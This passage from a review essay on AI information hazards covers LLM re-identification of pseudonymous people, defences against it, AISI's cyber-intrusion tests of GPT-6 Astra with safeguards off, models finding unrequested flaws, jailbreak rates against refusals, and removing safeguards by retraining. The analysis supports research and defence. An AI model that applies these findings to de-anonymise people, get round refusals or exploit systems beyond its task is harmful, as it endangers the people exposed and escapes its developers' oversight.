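Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% of the people without any web search. This blurs the taxonomy's distinction between leaks and inferences, because linking a new interview to a person requires both inference and facts about that person stored during training. Removing those facts from the training data would help in these cases, but not against an agent that can search the web.

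### Errors and cost

Models often guess wrong, which may limit the danger, but an attacker can use their confidence ratings to discard the weaker guesses. In Wen and Li's study, only 18–45% of all the names suggested by the six strongest search-enabled setups were correct, but among the names they rated highly, 89–97% were correct. This filtering does not work with every model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence "high" rather than "very high", it was right only 44% of the time.

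Wrong inferences also do harm. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else. In 82% of these cases, it named a specific, unrelated person. An employer looking for a whistleblower may then fire that person. This supports the 2022 taxonomy's decision to count false inferences as a risk.

Another objection is that a skilled investigator could reach the same conclusions. Lermen and colleagues agree, and say that the models use the same clues an investigator would. But they argue that pseudonymous users were safe because identifying them was expensive. If an investigator needs two hours per account, 10,000 accounts would take about ten years of full-time work. Running the agent on them would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

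This reply is convincing for ordinary users, whom nobody would have paid an investigator to identify. It is weaker for a dissident whom a government already wants to find, since the government could always afford an investigator. As with the home addresses that Grok gave out, the model mainly makes it cheaper to do harm that was already possible.

### Whether statistical inference breaches anyone's privacy

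A more fundamental objection is that inference from general patterns does not breach anyone's data. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would rise even if her records were not in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. Differential privacy limits only the harm from participation. If it also hid the finding, the study would be useless, and Mary would lose a good reason to quit smoking.

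*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to the US census. Critics had shown that differentially private census data was as good as the older data for predicting people's ethnicity from their names and addresses. The ten signatories, including Dwork, replied that the method should allow such predictions, and that to call them a privacy violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

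Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested the objection experimentally. Imputation means filling in a missing value from known ones. Given a person's known traits v, it picks the value t of the unknown trait with the highest probability Pr(t | v). Statisticians have done this since the 1970s, and it requires no access to a model trained on the person's data. Jayaraman and Evans asked whether having such a model helps. They used ordinary neural networks rather than language models, and tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. The table shows the share of the 100 most confident guesses that were right.

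| Similar records the attacker already has | Imputation without the model | Best attack using the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 50% |

The attacker gained almost nothing from the model when they had 5,000 records, but the model doubled their success rate when they had only 50, because it supplied knowledge of the population that they lacked. Most chatbot users similarly lack the knowledge about Pittsburgh weddings that a model could supply.

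The attack worked about equally well on people whose records were not in the training data. Differentially private training with ε = 1, a fairly strict setting, did not reduce its success. Jayaraman and Evans then removed the records of the most exposed Hispanic patients, about 39 on average, and retrained the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, because the model could learn the same pattern from other people's records, so people can't reliably prevent such an inference by withholding their own data.

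The objection is right that differential privacy doesn't address these inferences, and its inventors never promised that it would, but the inferences can still violate privacy. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, points out that a pattern learned from a whole population can reveal an individual's private information quite accurately, even under differential privacy. Mary's insurer learns only that her risk is higher than average, whereas a model may infer a forum user's home city with near certainty. On the contextual integrity view, remarks about a wedding that end up helping a stalker work out where to look have clearly left the setting in which their author shared them. The taxonomy is about harm to people, and as Jayaraman and Evans say, it makes no difference to the person harmed whether the model relied on their record or on a general pattern.

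### Removing the clues

People can try to protect themselves from such inferences by removing clues from their text. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that masked names, places, dates, ages and other details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Across the traits they tested, the tool lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points where the human labellers had found the trait easiest to spot, but by less than 8 points where they had found it hardest. The tool could delete "Melbourne", for instance, but miss "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with that city.

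Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 interviews, all of which at least one model had identified before.

| Defence | Average share of interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
| Mask these items and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that a specially trained model marks as revealing | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
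| Tell the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Averages across models make the protection look better than it is, because an attacker can try several models. After masking, 85.3% of the interviewees were still identified by at least one model. Adding false details protected interviewees better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and a model that is fooled may identify an innocent person instead. False details also make the text less useful to anyone who wants to know what the interviewee really said.

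The instruction to protect privacy had the lowest average, but it can't stop attackers who write their own instructions. When models withheld the name as instructed, they had already found it in 37% of cases, and in 58% they still described the person in some detail.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me!*, combine rewriting with a short string of tokens added to the end of a post. Their program chooses the string by trial and error to make a model asked about the author begin its answer with a refusal. On open models, the combination cut the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50% to below 5%. The program needs the model's token probabilities to find a good string, so Yan and colleagues could use only rewriting with closed models. Rewriting alone still lets the model guess, and guesses are often right for traits with few possible values, such as sex. An attacker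 who notices the added string can also delete it.

AI companies could try to detect and block re-identification, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this will work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They also suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of posts, which would slow attacks on many users at once.

### Where privacy research has looked

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in the position paper *Privacy is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to memorisation and too little to risks like these. They used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data. Another 43.6% dealt with exposure of users' conversations, and most of those studied techniques for keeping data off central servers. Only 5.8% studied inferring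 traits from text, images and other material, and 0.2% studied gathering scattered public information about a person.

The count somewhat understates work on inference, because Mireshghallah and Li classed attacks that infer traits of people in a model's training data, like those of Jayaraman and Evans, as training data leakage. A small share of papers also doesn't prove neglect, since some problems need less research than others. But their explanation for the imbalance is plausible: large research communities had already formed around tools such as differential privacy and encryption, which do little against a model that infers private facts from public posts.

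They are less convincing when they argue that exact copying of initial training data poses no significant risk, especially for text that appears fewer than four times. Many people's contact details appear on far more than four pages, and 16 copies were enough for the larger Hubble model to memorise invented biographies.

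## Revealing information that endangers safety or security

True information can be dangerous even when it isn't about a private person. Weidinger and colleagues gave four examples in 2021, and their 2022 version adds API keys leaked by Copilot.

| Example | Who could be harmed | Where the model would get the information |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's biggest security vulnerability | NASA and anyone who relies on its systems | Inference from a large body of documents |
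| The most reliable method of suicide | The person asking | Facts stored in training |
| Software flaws discussed in online threads | People who use the software | Discussions stored in training |
| Members of parliament who might take a bribe | The public | Inference from voting records and other clues |
| Working API keys | The keys' owners | Code stored in training |

The suicide example stands out because the information is not secret. Part of the harm comes from what the answer leaves out. Weidinger and colleagues call a bare factual answer "correct but poor" because the model could have recommended a helpline.

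A leaked API key is dangerous because anyone who has it can use it without expertise. However, the owner can cancel the key and create a new one, whereas nobody can revoke a method for making a weapon once it has leaked.

GPT-2's training data included discussion threads from GitHub. In some of them, people describe a fault that nobody has fixed despite many replies. An attacker could read the same thread, but would first have to know that it exists.

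### Repeating, piecing together and discovering

Copilot repeated keys it had stored, whereas the model in the NASA example pieces a secret together from many documents. Weidinger and colleagues call this "triangulating". They expected that future models might work out military strategies or business secrets in this way.

In the law on government secrets, this is called the *mosaic problem*. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when someone combines them. A 2009 US executive order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for secrecy. In a well-known case from 1979, the journalist Howard Morland worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article, but dropped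 the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

Mosaics are hard to guard against because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A developer who inspects training documents one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. But an official who worries about mosaics could justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might complete one. Weidinger and colleagues feared this kind of censorship in 2021.

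A model can also discover something nobody has written down, such as an unknown flaw in a program. The taxonomy covers only information that a model leaks or infers from its training data. "Infer" could be stretched to include some discoveries, since the source code of a popular program may be in the training data and its flaws follow from the code. But a model that runs experiments learns from how a real system reacts rather than from training data. The omission was reasonable at the time, because Weidinger and colleagues had set aside capabilities several years away.

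### Breaking into a network with no planted flaw

The clearest evidence of discovery comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building and securing the network with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

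| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network before April 2026.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. They could not have memorised a way into the network, because it was new and even its builders had not planned one.

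AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect public use. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test measures what the models can do under favourable conditions, and a well-staffed security team might have stopped them.

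Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges set in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. But models sometimes find new flaws without being asked to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-6 Astra could exploit 20 recently published flaws in a browser component. During the test, the model also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

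Finding a software flaw no longer requires much expertise or money. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he found a critical flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. It took him six hours with two free AI models. The models supplied nearly all of the skill, though one success does not show how often beginners would succeed.

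### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a person has to carry out the work by hand, so knowing the right answer may not be enough. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

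The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

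The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

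The benefit is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, where novices with and without access did about equally well.

The contrast suggests that test scores overstate how much models help people with laboratory work. But it is weak reassurance about the models of late 2026, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and their main result is imprecise. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

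### Questions about suicide

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots handle questions like the one in the 2021 taxonomy. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians graded each by the risk that a direct answer would help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times.

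None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest risk group, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. The study used single questions, so it does not show how chatbots respond in a long conversation in which a user gradually reveals their distress.

Counting direct answers also measures only part of what worried Weidinger and colleagues. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all reveals no methods, but it may leave a person in crisis without support. It may also refuse to tell a worried parent which medicines to lock away.

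### Who should learn about a software flaw

Suppose a model finds a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most web servers, that lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Linux's maintainers need this information to fix the flaw, but an attacker could use the same information against machines that are still unprotected.

Telling only the maintainers reduces the danger but does not remove it, because attentive readers can work out from the published fix where the flaw was, and many machines will run the old version for weeks. Let q be the chance that attackers find and exploit the flaw if the model's user keeps quiet, and r the chance that they exploit it before most machines have the fix if the user tells the maintainers. If the damage is the same either way, telling the maintainers is better when r is less than q.

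Better models raise both q and r. They raise q because attackers can use them to search for flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one automated run had confirmed 948 Linux flaws of this type and written fixes for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw, which many criminals could afford. Better models raise r because they can quickly turn a published flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of this skill, though OpenAI suspected that some of the test material was in the model's training data.

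So far, defenders seem to be making good use of the discoveries. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. But the head of the NCSC expected attacks to increase, because people can now find long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) describes another NCSC official's argument that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

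The balance is better for organisations that can fix their own systems immediately. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to search a test copy of its research platform for flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw that would have let attackers impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. Here r was close to zero because nobody else had to install the fix.

### Keeping knowledge out of training

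A developer can try to ensure that a model never learns dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents on dangerous biology. Their filter works in two steps:

1. A program checks each document for at least two terms from a list that includes words such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents pass and need no further check.
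2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers dangerous.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed every document the first step had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological weapons, as measured by harmless questions used in place of dangerous ones. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

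The protection from filtering is hard to undo. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and retrain it to remove its safeguards, often within a few hundred training steps. But the models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. O'Brien and colleagues added a method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, which helped. However, none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

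Filtering can also remove knowledge that honest users need. A word such as "pathogen" appears in hospital guidelines and textbooks, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. The developer can't easily restore the missing knowledge for one trusted customer, such as a medical researcher. Filtering is also a poor way to stop a model from finding software flaws, because the model finds them through a general ability to understand code, which a useful coding assistant needs.

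### Refusing at the point of use

The alternative is to let the model learn the material and refuse to help when a request looks dangerous. This lets developers treat users differently. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers, planned to extend access to more defenders, and set the model to refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky.

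Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is less reliable than keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors for misuse, so this is only a rough illustration of why a high refusal rate may not stop a persistent attacker.

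Refusals also obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI expected its checks to slow or stop some defensive security work and some tasks that appear unrelated to security.

A developer can't make an open-weight model keep refusing requests once someone has retrained it. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber abilities, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. If the gap stays small, refusals by the leading developers' models delay access to a dangerous ability more than they prevent it. But AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the larger advances that came later in 2026.

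### Whether this risk belongs with privacy

Grouping dangerous knowledge with private data makes sense because both involve true information that a model may have stored or worked out, and both can cause harm without anyone intending it. API keys and trade secrets closely resemble private data because they belong to a particular owner who wants them kept confidential, and a model leaks them the same way it leaks a phone number.

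Knowledge about weapons is less similar to private data. A leaked address mainly endangers one household, whereas a pathogen could harm millions of people who have no connection with the training data. No particular person has the right to demand the removal of such knowledge. Differential privacy does not help, because knowledge of biology is spread over thousands of documents.

The risk also overlaps with malicious use, the area where the 2021 taxonomy puts help with cyberattacks and weapons. An AI agent may be able to cause harm without revealing anything, for example by breaking into a network on someone's instructions without telling them how it got in. "Information hazard" doesn't describe this harm well, because it comes from how the agent uses what it discovers.

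In a later taxonomy, published in 2023, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues put privacy infringement and the spread of dangerous information under separate headings within one area, "Information & Safety Harms". The area's definition also includes "generating" information, so it could cover information that a model discovers.

The AI risk repository separates these risks more sharply. It places leaks and inferences of personal data, along with the loss of confidential business information, under privacy and security, and it places cyberattacks and weapons under malicious actors. Weapons fit more naturally there, but harm without malice becomes harder to classify. For example, a well-meaning user who posts a newly discovered flaw online before anyone has fixed it could help an attacker without violating anyone's privacy or acting maliciously.
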